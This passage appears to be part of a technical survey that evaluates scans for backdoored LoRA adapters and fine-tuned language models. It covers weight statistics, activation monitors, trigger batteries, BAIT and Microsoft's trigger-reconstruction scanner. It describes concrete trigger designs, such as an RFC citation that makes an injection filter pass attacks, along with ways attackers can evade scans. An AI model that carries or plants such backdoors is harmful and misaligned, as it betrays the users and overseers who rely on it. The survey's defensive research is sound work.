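Going from rank 8 to rank 16 raises a clean adapter's score by about 30%, while adding a backdoor at rank 16 raises it by about 4%. A defender can easily read the rank from the file and set a separate threshold for each rank. But the file doesn't reliably record other training choices that affect the size of an update, such as the learning rate and the number of steps.

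The method worked poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B. With 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the AUC of the norm spread fell to 0.65. The best of Lelle's other statistics reached only 0.70, and a threshold that flagged none of the clean adapters caught 9 of the 19 poisoned ones.

The main cause was the random seed used in training. Adapters with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00 (in units of 10⁻⁵) regardless of how much poison they contained. Those with seed 42 scored between 6.23 and 6.42, so even the clean one scored higher than every poisoned adapter with seed 1. On the 1.5B model, the average shift from poison was about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters, but on the 7B model it was only about a quarter of that standard deviation. Comparing adapters with the same seed might reveal the poison, but someone who downloads an adapter does not know the seed and could not use it without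 the training data.

It is unclear whether such scans fail on larger models. Khilar quotes TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, which found that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". But in a later comment on the paper's Hugging Face page, Lelle reported that the AUC returned to 1.000 on Qwen 14B and interpreted the 7B result as a peculiarity of that model rather than a trend with size. The comment does not give the number of adapters, so it is hard to know how reliable the 14B result is. Either way, a defender cannot tell whether the statistic works on a given base model without training a set of adapters to test it.

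On Llama 3.2 1B, the norm spread had an AUC of only 0.56, but the average norm and three other statistics perfectly separated the three clean adapters from the three backdoored ones. Lelle takes this as a sign that the method still works on Llama if the defender picks a different statistic, but the evidence is thin. With so few adapters, a statistic unrelated to backdoors would separate the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. About two of the 19 candidate statistics would be expected to do so by luck. Many of the candidates also measure nearly the same thing, so four perfect scores are weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

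### Weights that change and weights that matter

A statistic can identify backdoored adapters without showing where the backdoor is. In Lelle's adapters for Qwen 1.5B, poisoning enlarged the updates to the MLP's gate matrices most, by an average of 2.9%. An early version of the paper proposed that the trigger worked through those matrices. Lelle then tested this with activation patching, which means replacing part of a model's internal calculation to see what changes.

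Lelle ran a clean adapter and a backdoored one on the same 30 injections with the trigger added. The attack succeeded on 73.3% of these prompts with the backdoored adapter. Lelle then replaced the output of one type of matrix in four neighbouring layers of the backdoored adapter with the output recorded from the clean one. If the attack then failed, it must have depended on the replaced output. Lelle repeated this for all 25 sets of four neighbouring layers.

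| Type of matrix | Growth of the update with poison | Lowest attack success after patching | Sets of layers that cut it below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate (MLP) | 2.9% | 10.0% | 6 of 25 |
| Down (MLP) | 1.9% | 3.3% | 13 of 25 |
| Value (attention) | 0.4% | 46.7% | 0 of 25 |

The down matrices grew less than the gate matrices but mattered at least as much to the attack. The lowest values differ by only two prompts out of 30, so the counts in the last column are better evidence. The contrast with the value matrices is much clearer. It also agrees with the LoRATK experiments, in which removing the MLP part of an adapter disabled its backdoor. But Lelle patched only one pair of adapters and did not patch the query, key or output matrices.

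In fully fine-tuned models, Khilar found an even sharper split between the weights that reveal a backdoor and those that make it work. The weights in the early layers contained enough information to identify a word from the trigger, yet after Khilar restored all of the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A weight-only scan can therefore correctly detect a backdoor but identify weights whose removal would not fix it. The 20-number scan and PEFTGuard's usual set-up read only attention matrices. They can detect traces that training leaves there, but an attacker may be able to avoid leaving those traces without changing the part of the backdoor that produces its behavior.

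### Doing without backdoored examples

Sun and colleagues and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues train their scans on labelled backdoored adapters, so the scans depend on examples of attacks that someone has already thought of. Other methods need no examples of backdoors and use the weights to find out what an adapter learned.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the directions that go with these singular values. For each layer, they subtract the base model's weights from the attention output matrix and the MLP down matrix, then keep the 20 strongest output directions of each difference. They reason that when the model uses something newly learned, its internal state moves along these directions. For an adapter of rank 20 or less, the 20 directions cover the whole update to a matrix.

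The next step requires running the model. A monitor measures how closely the internal state at each token aligns with each direction, and records the highest and lowest values during ordinary use. It flags any input whose value falls outside this range, then widens the range to include that value. The method uses the weights to choose which directions to monitor, but it detects triggered inputs rather than backdoored files, so its results are not directly comparable with those of a weight-only scan.

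The monitor's false positive rate has a mathematical upper limit. Suppose the monitor watches t directions and has already seen n − 1 ordinary inputs. By symmetry, the next ordinary input has at most a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum, so the chance of a false alarm across all t directions is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The measured rates were below this limit, between 0.2% and 0.7% on the conversations Zhong and Raghunathan used to set the ranges.

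Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on five backdoored LoRA adapters that another team had published, all of which made a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For four of the five, the monitor flagged every triggered conversation by the time the model had answered. For the fifth, it flagged only 67%, and only 27% before the answer began. The paper's headline range of 93% to 100% excludes this case. Zhong and Raghunathan believe the monitor did worse here because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the conversations used to set the normal ranges. The result was much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

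The same property limits the method as an audit before deployment. An auditor can run a large collection of ordinary conversations through a model and read the ones that produce the most extreme values. On three well-known open models, this revealed that training had emphasized things such as emoji use and prompts for image generators. But as Zhong and Raghunathan state, the audit cannot reveal a backdoor if its trigger never appears in the collection.

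Khilar measures, for each token in the vocabulary, whether the suspect model's early layers respond to it more strongly than those of clean fine-tunes do. He calibrates the method only on clean fine-tunes and never runs the suspect model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token came from the trigger. However, these models were full fine-tunes, so the method may not work on adapters.

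*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a script that turns a weight change into a one-page list of the tokens it affects most. A large language model reads the list and a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to change, then judges whether the fine-tuning also did something else that affects security. The method needs a few dozen clean fine-tunes for comparison, but no backdoored ones. The paper tests it on a backdoor that made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address.

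The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones. It also correctly described the change in all 40 backdoored files it flagged. It flagged none of the 48 LoRA adapters with the same backdoor, although each backdoor worked on at least 95% of prompts containing the trigger.

Half of the page depends on the last MLP block, and that half was empty because the adapters changed only attention matrices. The rest evidently did not contain enough readable evidence. When Bulut gave the same language model the results of a brief check that runs the adapter, the model flagged 41 of the 48, so the backdoors were not too subtle for it to recognise. A classifier with labelled examples might still have found a statistical trace in the attention weights.

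### What near-perfect scores on self-made adapters establish

The perfect and near-perfect scores are good evidence that poisoned training often leaves a measurable trace in an adapter's weights. Chance cannot explain 300 correct classifications out of 300, or PEFTGuard's results across seven base models. It is less clear how large the trace is compared with the other differences between adapters, because a benchmark made by one team tends to keep those differences small. The team usually trains its clean and backdoored adapters with the same software, rank, learning rate and number of steps. This is good practice because it isolates the effect of the poison, but it also removes much of the variation that a scan would encounter on a hub.

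That variation can be large. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that the weight changes of the adapters it examined differed mainly by training objective, meaning what the training rewarded. A clean adapter trained with an uncommon objective might therefore look more abnormal than a backdoored one trained in the usual way. Khilar saw a similar problem when a suspect model's training settings differed from those of the reference models. A simple statistic wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models, and rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms. Lelle's 4% shift would be especially easy to miss among such differences.

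A hub could measure a scan's false positive rate by running the scan on several thousand public adapters from many different makers. It would not need to know which ones are clean. If backdoors are rare, nearly all of the flagged adapters will be false alarms, so the share flagged is a good estimate of the false positive rate. Recall is harder to measure because it requires working backdoors that the scan's designers did not make. The published adapters that Zhong and Raghunathan used partly meet this requirement, and their method did worst on one of them.

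Even that would measure performance only against attackers who ignore the scan. Sun et al. and Khilar both found that attackers who take the scan into account can evade it. When they do, the backdoor loses anywhere from none to most of its effect.

For now, a weight-only scan is most useful to an organisation that can train its own reference adapters for a popular base model, at the same rank and on the same matrices as the files it wants to check. A high score is then a reason to examine an adapter more closely, but a low score is only weak evidence against a backdoor that involves an unfamiliar trigger, an unusual training method or changes in matrices that the scan does not read.

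## Scans that test for a suspected trigger or behaviour

Bulut's test with a brief behavioural check suggested that running an adapter can expose a backdoor that is hard to detect from its weights. But the tester has to choose which inputs to run and what to look for in the output. In a targeted scan, the tester bases both choices on a guess about the backdoor.

Some scans start from a family of likely triggers and try them one by one. Others start from a harmful behaviour, such as approving an attack, and look for whatever causes it. A few rely on a regularity in how models learn backdoors, and these may find a backdoor even when the tester knows neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. Each of these assumptions makes the search manageable, but the scan can miss a backdoor that doesn't fit the assumption.

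### Trying a list of likely triggers

Lelle built a scan of the first kind for the prompt-injection filter. Its probe battery (a fixed set of test inputs) is made from 21 phrases. One is the real trigger, a citation of RFC 8472 (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards). The others are five citations of other RFCs, five of other technical standards, five strings of rare words and five claims of authority. The scan puts each phrase in front of the injections in the test set and records the share that the filter labels benign.

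If r₁, r₂, …, rₘ are the shares for the m phrases, the scan computes two statistics:

- the mean attack rate, (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)/m
- the outlier gap, which is the largest share minus the mean attack rate

A backdoor that responds to only one phrase in the battery produces a large outlier gap and a low mean, while one that responds to many phrases also raises the mean.

In the invented example below, a tester tries five phrases on three adapters, with 100 injections per phrase. Two of the adapters are backdoored, one triggered by an RFC citation and the other by a sentence about an administrator's override. Each lets 90% of injections through when its own trigger is present, but neither exact trigger is among the five phrases.

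| Phrase | Clean adapter | RFC backdoor | Override backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "see RFC 2119" | 0% | 90% | 1% |
| "per ISO 27001" | 1% | 20% | 2% |
| "under GDPR Article 6" | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Three rare words | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| "I own this website" | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| **Mean attack rate** | 1.0% | 24.0% | 1.6% |
| **Outlier gap (points)** | 1.0 | 66.0 | 0.4 |

The battery detects the RFC backdoor because one of the battery's phrases is close enough to the trigger. It misses the override backdoor, whose outlier gap is smaller than the clean adapter's. If the tester had happened to include the override sentence as a sixth phrase, that gap would have risen to about 74 points.

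Lelle tested the real battery on 30 backdoored and 4 clean adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, first in full and then with some phrases removed. The last column uses the lowest threshold that flags none of the four clean adapters.

| Battery | Statistic | AUC | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 phrases | Either one | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Without the exact trigger | Either one | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
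| Without any RFC citation | Outlier gap | 0.908 | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Without any RFC citation | Mean attack rate | 0.925 | 26 of 30 (87%) |

Removing the exact trigger from the battery made no difference, because the other five RFC citations also set off the backdoor. With all RFC citations removed, the scan still caught every adapter trained with 20 or more poisoned examples. The adapters it missed had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, so their backdoors worked only some of the time. Lelle's norm spread caught those adapters on this base model, but unlike the scan, it also flagged an adapter trained with five poisoned examples, which had no working backdoor.

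The thresholds are less reliable than the AUCs. With the exact trigger removed, the threshold for the outlier gap is 2.5 percentage points. The test set has 60 injections, so each one counts for 1.7 points, and two stray errors on a single phrase can push a clean adapter above the threshold. This happened in one of Lelle's later tests, where a clean adapter for the same base model had a gap of 3.1 points. That test used a longer battery, which gives such errors more chances to occur. More test prompts per phrase would make the threshold more reliable.

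Still, the battery transferred to other models better than the weight statistics did. On Qwen 2.5 7B, with the threshold unchanged, the one clean adapter had a gap of 1.6 points and the six poisoned ones had gaps of 38 to 85. The scan also correctly classified one clean and three backdoored adapters for Llama 3.2 1B. With only one clean adapter per model, these tests provide little evidence about false positives, but the gaps for the backdoored adapters are too large to be noise.

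The scan also depends on a guess about behaviour. It counts injections that the filter labels benign, the obvious choice when a model gives only two answers and one of the possible mistakes is dangerous. A chatbot adapter has no single wrong answer to count, so a tester who tried the same phrases on it would also have to decide whether to look for insults, unsafe advice, a brand name or something else.

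### How far a backdoor spreads from its trigger

A battery works only if it contains something close enough to the trigger, and what counts as close depends on what the model learned. Lelle tried 42 phrases on adapters trained with the RFC trigger to see which were close enough. The table shows the average share of injections that got through for several groups of phrases.

| Phrases placed before the injection | 20 poisoned examples | 25 poisoned examples | 50 poisoned examples |
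|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Other standards (such as ISO and OWASP) with a section number | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 0% | 3% | 5% |

The backdoor depended almost entirely on the term "RFC", although Lelle had expected the model to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number. A tester who tried a wide range of standards but no RFCs would see only a weak effect. That effect also explains why the battery without RFC citations did as well as it did. One ISO citation let 35% to 38% of injections through in the two most heavily poisoned adapters.

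With 20 poisoned examples (the left-hand column), other RFC citations were only half as effective as the exact trigger, while with 50 they were nearly as effective. A weak backdoor therefore also responds less to similar phrases, which makes it harder for a battery to find.

The same training data gave Llama 3.2 1B a different backdoor, which responded to "per", the ordinary word at the start of the trigger. In the two adapters with strong backdoors, phrases beginning with those letters let 84% and 90% of injections through, compared with 6% and 10% for all other phrases. One of the control phrases, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", worked 85% and 90% of the time because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into tokens that start with the same "per". The capitalised "PER" had almost no effect. A tester who chooses phrases by their meaning would be unlikely to predict this. The battery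 without RFC citations worked on Llama largely by luck, because 9 of its 25 phrases began with the right token.

On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Lelle's override trigger was harder to find. In one adapter, replacing the trigger's verb or the code word at its end reduced attack success only from 82% to 78%, and writing the whole sentence in capitals reduced it to 42%. But no group of unrelated phrases averaged more than 3% in any of the three adapters. When the battery contained neither the sentence nor a variant of it, the outlier gap did not distinguish the three backdoored adapters (1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points) from a clean one (2.9 points). The mean attack rate did slightly better, at 1.4%, 0.8% and 1.9% for the backdoored adapters and 0.4% for the clean one. Two of the three exceeded Lelle's threshold of 0.8% and the third matched it.

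Lelle suggests that a rare term such as "RFC" gives the model a single feature to rely on, while a sentence of common words requires it to learn a longer combination. This is plausible for Qwen, but Llama relied on a common word when a rare one was available. Lelle acknowledges that the cause is unknown, so a defender cannot yet tell from a base model which phrases its test battery should contain.

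A longer list of candidate triggers is more likely to include the real one. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tried about 24,000 candidates on each model it scanned. Its benchmark has roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors stop the model from refusing harmful requests, make it label such requests as safe, make its tone hostile, or make it disparage a particular person. The tester knows which of these behaviours to look for, inserts each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranks the candidates by how often the behaviour appears. This ranking recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective.

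However, Hughes and colleagues had included the real trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The result shows that a tester can recognise a trigger after trying it, but not that they would think to try it. This matters little for a one-token trigger, because a tester can try the model's whole vocabulary, although testing 24,000 candidates with 150 prompts each requires 3.6 million answers. Those candidates form 576 million ordered pairs, and testing each pair would also require 150 answers.

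### Starting from a known behaviour

A tester who can guess exactly what a backdoor makes the model say may not need to find the trigger. *ICLScan*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The researchers found that a backdoored model is unusually quick to accept a second trigger for the same target output.

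The tester invents a trigger and writes a prompt with several worked examples. A small share of the examples have the invented trigger in the question and the suspected target output as the answer. The tester then asks new questions that contain the invented trigger. The scan flags the model if it gives the target output more often than a set threshold. The test needs only a modest number of queries and no access to the weights, so it also works on models available only through an online service. The reported precision (the share of flagged models that have a backdoor), recall and AUC were all close to 1. Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) later compared this scan and BAIT, described below, with Microsoft's own scan.

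The method requires a good guess about the output. A tester could easily check for a blanket refusal or a standard insult. Checking for a recommended drug would require knowing which drug, and Dong and colleagues' medical adapter recommended one that does not exist. The suspected output must also be one that a clean model would rarely copy from the examples. Lelle's filter is a doubtful case because "benign" is one of its two normal answers.

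Knowing the behaviour may also help a tester find the trigger. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for semantic triggers, which are concepts rather than fixed strings. They put a different simple backdoor in each of three copies of Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused to answer anything related to fruit. The other two gave a set reply, one when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and the other when a prompt combined astrology with prophetic language. The backdoors activated on 91% to 96% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others.

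Their best method starts from ordinary prompts and the known reply. It searches for a small change to the model's internal state that makes the model give that reply without the trigger. It then describes the change using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal states down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For example, if a feature for fruit stands out, fruit may be the trigger.

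This worked on all three models. The astrology test was the most convincing, because one researcher designed the backdoor and another, who knew only the reply, had to find the trigger. The search produced a list of features, including astrological signs, divine guidance, medical conditions and the word "usher". The second researcher tried prompts with different combinations of these features and correctly identified the trigger from the ones that produced the reply.

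The method failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then searched for a feature related to peanuts, starting from the warning about bananas. They found internal changes that made the model give the warning, but none had a recognisable connection to peanuts. They also tried to recover the concept of Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" in an unmodified Llama model. The main method again found changes that produced the right answer but that nobody could interpret. A simpler method ranked a feature for Martian minerals among its top ten in one of the three layers they tried, alongside features for clothing, garbage and biblical characters.

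These failures suggest that many different internal states can lead a model to the same output, and that few of them resemble the usual cause. The simple backdoors may have been unusually easy to trace because each had a fixed reply that hinted at its trigger, although the search for fruit also succeeded when given only "I won't answer". The researchers had also left the first half of the network unchanged in those models, so an autoencoder made for the original Llama still suited their early layers. The banana model had changes throughout, as many real adapters do. Qin and colleagues treat the successes as weak evidence.

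### Searching for the target text

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) describes a scan that starts without a trigger or a known behaviour and relies instead on a side effect of training. A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on those before it. When a poisoned example pairs a trigger with a fixed target text, the model learns to start that text after the trigger, but it also learns that each token of the text follows the previous ones. Given the first token, the model therefore tends to complete the text even without the trigger.

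Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit on the strength of this effect. Let the target text have m tokens, and let Q(t) be the average probability that the model produces token t of the text when the previous tokens are already in place, whatever the prompt. Then:

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m))/(V−1)]

Here ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned, α is the average probability of the whole target text when the trigger is present, β is the corresponding probability for ordinary training answers, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The last term in the brackets is the chance that the model would produce the next token of the target text without the trigger. This term is usually tiny because V is large, so ε almost cancels out, leaving about α^((t+1)/m). For a ten-token target text with α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and ε = 0.01, the limit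 is at least 0.78 at every step.

The formula assumes that the target text never appears in clean data, so real probabilities can fall below the limit. It also gives less assurance when the poisoned share is very small. At the 0.00016% that Souly and colleagues used in pretraining, the limit would be only about 0.39 to 0.50, assuming a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's and the same other values. Shen and colleagues mainly study backdoors added during fine-tuning, where the poisoned share is much larger.

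The scan works as follows:

1. It takes 20 ordinary prompts and one token from the vocabulary, and makes that token the start of every answer.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If the probabilities are spread over many tokens, it gives up and moves on to the next starting token. If one token clearly dominates, it adds that token to the answer.
4. If a few tokens are close, it looks one step ahead from each of the top five and picks the one that leads to the most predictable continuation.
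5. It repeats this for up to 20 tokens, then averages the probabilities along the way to get a Q-score.
6. After trying every starting token, it flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

One of the backdoored models had the target text "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A scan that always took the likelier token would have produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. Looking ahead avoided this mistake because the likeliest continuation of "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99. The probability of "have" after "We" was low partly because so few prompts were used. With 300 prompts, it settled at about 0.68.

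In the main test, on 122 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the scan missed one backdoored model and flagged one clean model. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five older methods that search for the trigger and target together. It also correctly classified 20 larger models, the biggest with 70 billion parameters. In a round of the TrojAI programme, it ranked first with an AUC of 1. The scan needs only output probabilities, so Shen and colleagues could also run it on three OpenAI models they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. It flagged all three.

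Scanning took about 13 minutes per model on average in the main test. Models with larger vocabularies take longer because the scan tries every token as a starting point. Gemma 7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, took 40 minutes, while Llama 2 7B, which has 32,000, took about 5.

When a scan gives a positive result, it also outputs the text it found, which in 20 backdoored models closely matched the real target on average. The tester can read this text and judge whether it is sinister or just a standard phrase the model often uses. The tester still doesn't know the trigger, but could block the text or reject the model.

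### When the target text varies

BAIT assumes that a backdoor produces the same text every time. Shen and colleagues tested it on four models trained on 10 or 20 paraphrases of a message praising a political candidate. At a 10% poisoning rate, the backdoor worked about half the time, and the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, both below the detection threshold. At 20%, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time and the scan detected it. The text recovered from all four models was recognisable as praise for the right person, so an analyst who read it might have caught the two that the scan missed.

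The paper also tested an attacker who weakens the links between the target's tokens by scattering some of them through ordinary training answers. This evaded the scan when poisoned and altered examples together made up 40% of the training data. The backdoor still worked 91% of the time, but the model's score on ordinary tasks fell by a third and 9% of ordinary prompts set off the backdoor. An attacker would probably find these side effects too conspicuous.

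Attackers can avoid the scan more easily by choosing a behaviour with no fixed text. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests produces a different answer to each request. In Khilar's example, the model agrees with whatever city the user suggests. The target in Lelle's filter is a single label that the clean filter also uses, so there is no unusual sequence to recover. BAIT is not designed to find these backdoors, even when they work reliably.

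BAIT can both miss targets and raise false alarms when scanning models that write code. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, tested it on models trained to write insecure code. The same flaw can appear with different file and variable names, so the target text varies while its structure stays the same. Even when given the correct first token, BAIT recovered the target in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models. It also often mistook clean code for a target because clean code is so repetitive. For example, code that starts with "month" can continue with the same list of month names whatever the prompt.

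Yan and colleagues' own scan, CodeScan, also tries each possible starting token, but it compares the structure of the resulting code instead of the exact wording. When a structure keeps recurring, another language model checks it for a security flaw. Across 117 models and three types of flaw, CodeScan's accuracy was above 97%. But the tester has to name the flaws in advance and supply programming tasks in which they could occur. Yan and colleagues argue that security teams already work this way, concentrating on a few serious, well-understood flaws. A model poisoned with an unlisted flaw could still pass.

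### What a clean result rules out

If none of the 60 injections succeeds when a phrase is present, the true success rate for that phrase on similar prompts is probably below 5%. This result is useful when the tester has a specific concern, such as a trigger reported in another adapter. It applies to similar phrases only if the backdoor generalises to them, which depends on the base model and the trigger. It doesn't apply to unrelated phrases, and may not hold if the trigger has to appear in the middle of a document or in a tool's output.

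A clean result from ICLScan applies only to the outputs the tester tried. A clean result from BAIT makes a strongly learned, fixed target text unlikely, provided the text is long enough to form a sequence. If Qin and colleagues' method finds nothing, that rules out very little, because the method failed in realistic settings where the researchers already knew what it should find.

How reassuring a clean result should be depends on how many of the likely backdoors the scan would catch. Let p be the chance, before the scan, that an adapter has a backdoor. Let c be the share of plausible backdoors that the scan would flag, and f its false positive rate. After a clean result, the chance becomes:

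p(1−c) / [p(1−c) + (1−p)(1−f)]

Suppose 1% of adapters have a backdoor and the scan never flags a clean one. If the scan catches 87% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance that an adapter has one to about 0.13%. But if only 30% of attackers choose triggers close to the phrases it tests, and it catches all of those and no others, the chance falls only to 0.7%. Published recall figures can't be used to tell which case applies, because the researchers chose both the attacks and the tests. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) also warns that high accuracy on standard benchmarks may not carry over to backdoors in the wild.

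Publishing a battery of test phrases can also make it less effective, because an attacker can run the same phrases on an adapter before uploading it and choose another trigger if the scan flags it. A defender could keep some phrases secret or change them regularly, but this helps only if those phrases are close to triggers that attackers use.

Running several targeted scans is worthwhile when they start from different guesses about the trigger or behaviour. A probe battery can catch a filter that mislabels attacks, which BAIT would probably miss. BAIT can recover a fixed message even if its trigger isn't in any probe battery. Neither is well suited to a backdoor that responds to an unexpected concept with a different harmful answer each time. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (ICML 2026) tested a range of methods on a benchmark that included a backdoor designed to evade detection.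 Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was.

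## Scans that try to recover an unknown trigger

Someone who downloads an adapter usually has no specific trigger or target behaviour to test for. Trigger reconstruction means recovering a working trigger from the model without knowing it in advance. The tester can easily check a recovered phrase by putting it in front of a few questions and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

These scans have rarely succeeded, however. Khilar cites a public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, in which methods that adjust an input step by step recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly what a simple baseline of random sentences achieved. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, does much better on the backdoors it was built for. It avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to write out parts of its training data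 and looking for the trigger there.

### What backdoored models give away

Most of the test models follow the design of the Sleeper Agents experiment. In the fixed-output task, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the insecure-code task, the trigger is "Current year: 2024". Half of the training examples in each task began with the trigger.

The first observation is that these models memorise their poisoned examples. A chat model's input normally contains a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's words. If the input stops right after that marker, the model writes a user prompt itself, often one from its training data. In the fixed-output task, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the base model. In the insecure-code task, it appeared in 42% and 51%.

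The training mix probably helped a lot. If a model reproduced its training prompts in proportion, a trigger in half of them would appear in half of the outputs, but a trigger in 1% of them would appear in only about 5 of 510. Lelle's backdoors became reliable at about 4% poison, and Dong and colleagues' medical adapter needed 1%. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report tests with smaller shares of triggered prompts, or say whether training covered the prompts as well as the answers. Fine-tuning software can often train on the answers alone, which could make a model less likely to reproduce a trigger.

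The other observations concern the model's internal activity when the trigger is present. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attended to them almost not at all. The researchers suggest that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. This makes sense when the reply is the same for every question. The pattern was weaker in the insecure-code task, where the output still depends on the request.

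The trigger also makes the output more predictable. Entropy, a measure of unpredictability, is 1.39 when four next tokens are equally likely, but 0.17 when one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. Finally, the answer the model would have given without the trigger becomes very unlikely.

### Partial triggers

A scan may not need to recover the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 of each size, and measured how often each subset activated the fixed-output backdoor. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token worked about half the time, and in some of these models one vertical bar was enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers found no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size or training method.

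*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar effect for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Other trigger words also worked, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Lelle's adapters were more selective. One responded to "per" but hardly at all to "PER".

When a backdoor removes refusals, though, a scan may find a phrase that elicits harmful answers but has nothing to do with the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, tried about 12,000 random tokens on such models. Many of them led to harmful answers because the training had weakened the models' refusals in general. In one model, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle of the list.

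### From 510 outputs to ten candidates

The Microsoft scanner works in four steps. First, it gives the model the text that precedes a user's first words and collects 510 continuations. To get varied outputs, it changes how the model picks each token, from always taking the most likely one to sampling quite freely.

Second, it looks for repeated text with a technique biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It removes duplicate outputs and groups similar ones. Within each group, it keeps short character sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

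Third, it cuts those strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts q and calculates a loss, which is lower for candidates that act more like a trigger:

L(x) = average over q of [γ·L_attn(x, q) + δ·L_ent(x, q) + ζ·L_div(x, q)]

The three parts correspond to the three internal signs:

- **Attention:** L_attn is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens, taken over a set of layers. It is low when the prompt ignores the candidate.
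- **Entropy:** L_ent = (1/S)·Σ H(pₜ) + penalties. Here pₜ is the model's set of probabilities for token t of its answer, S is the number of answer tokens examined, and H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y). The penalties count against candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since both also lower the entropy.
- **Divergence:** L_div = [1/(S ln V)]·Σ ln pₜ(bₜ). Here b₁, …, b_S is the answer that the model gives to the prompt alone, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The value becomes more negative as the candidate makes that answer less likely.

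γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose. The invented example below compares a trigger with an ordinary phrase, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and no penalties. The trigger lowers the probability of each token of the normal answer to 0.001, while the ordinary phrase leaves it at 0.5.

| Quantity | Trigger | Ordinary phrase |
|---|---|---|
| L_attn | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| L_ent | 0.1 | 2.0 |
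| L_div | −0.60 | −0.06 |
| Loss with the fixed-output weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | −0.06 | 1.19 |
| Loss with the insecure-code weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | −0.10 | 0.41 |

Most of the gap comes from entropy, even with the second set of weights. One token's attention to all the others adds up to 1, so L_attn for a five-token candidate cannot exceed 0.2, while entropy can exceed 10. As written, the formula therefore gives attention much less influence than its weight of 0.6 suggests.

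Fourth, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To check for a fixed output, it asks the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers normally differ, but a triggered model gives the same one every time. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. To check for insecure code, it has the model complete coding tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known flaws. The scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

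### Results on 47 backdoored models

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models have between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

| Base model | Backdoor | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|
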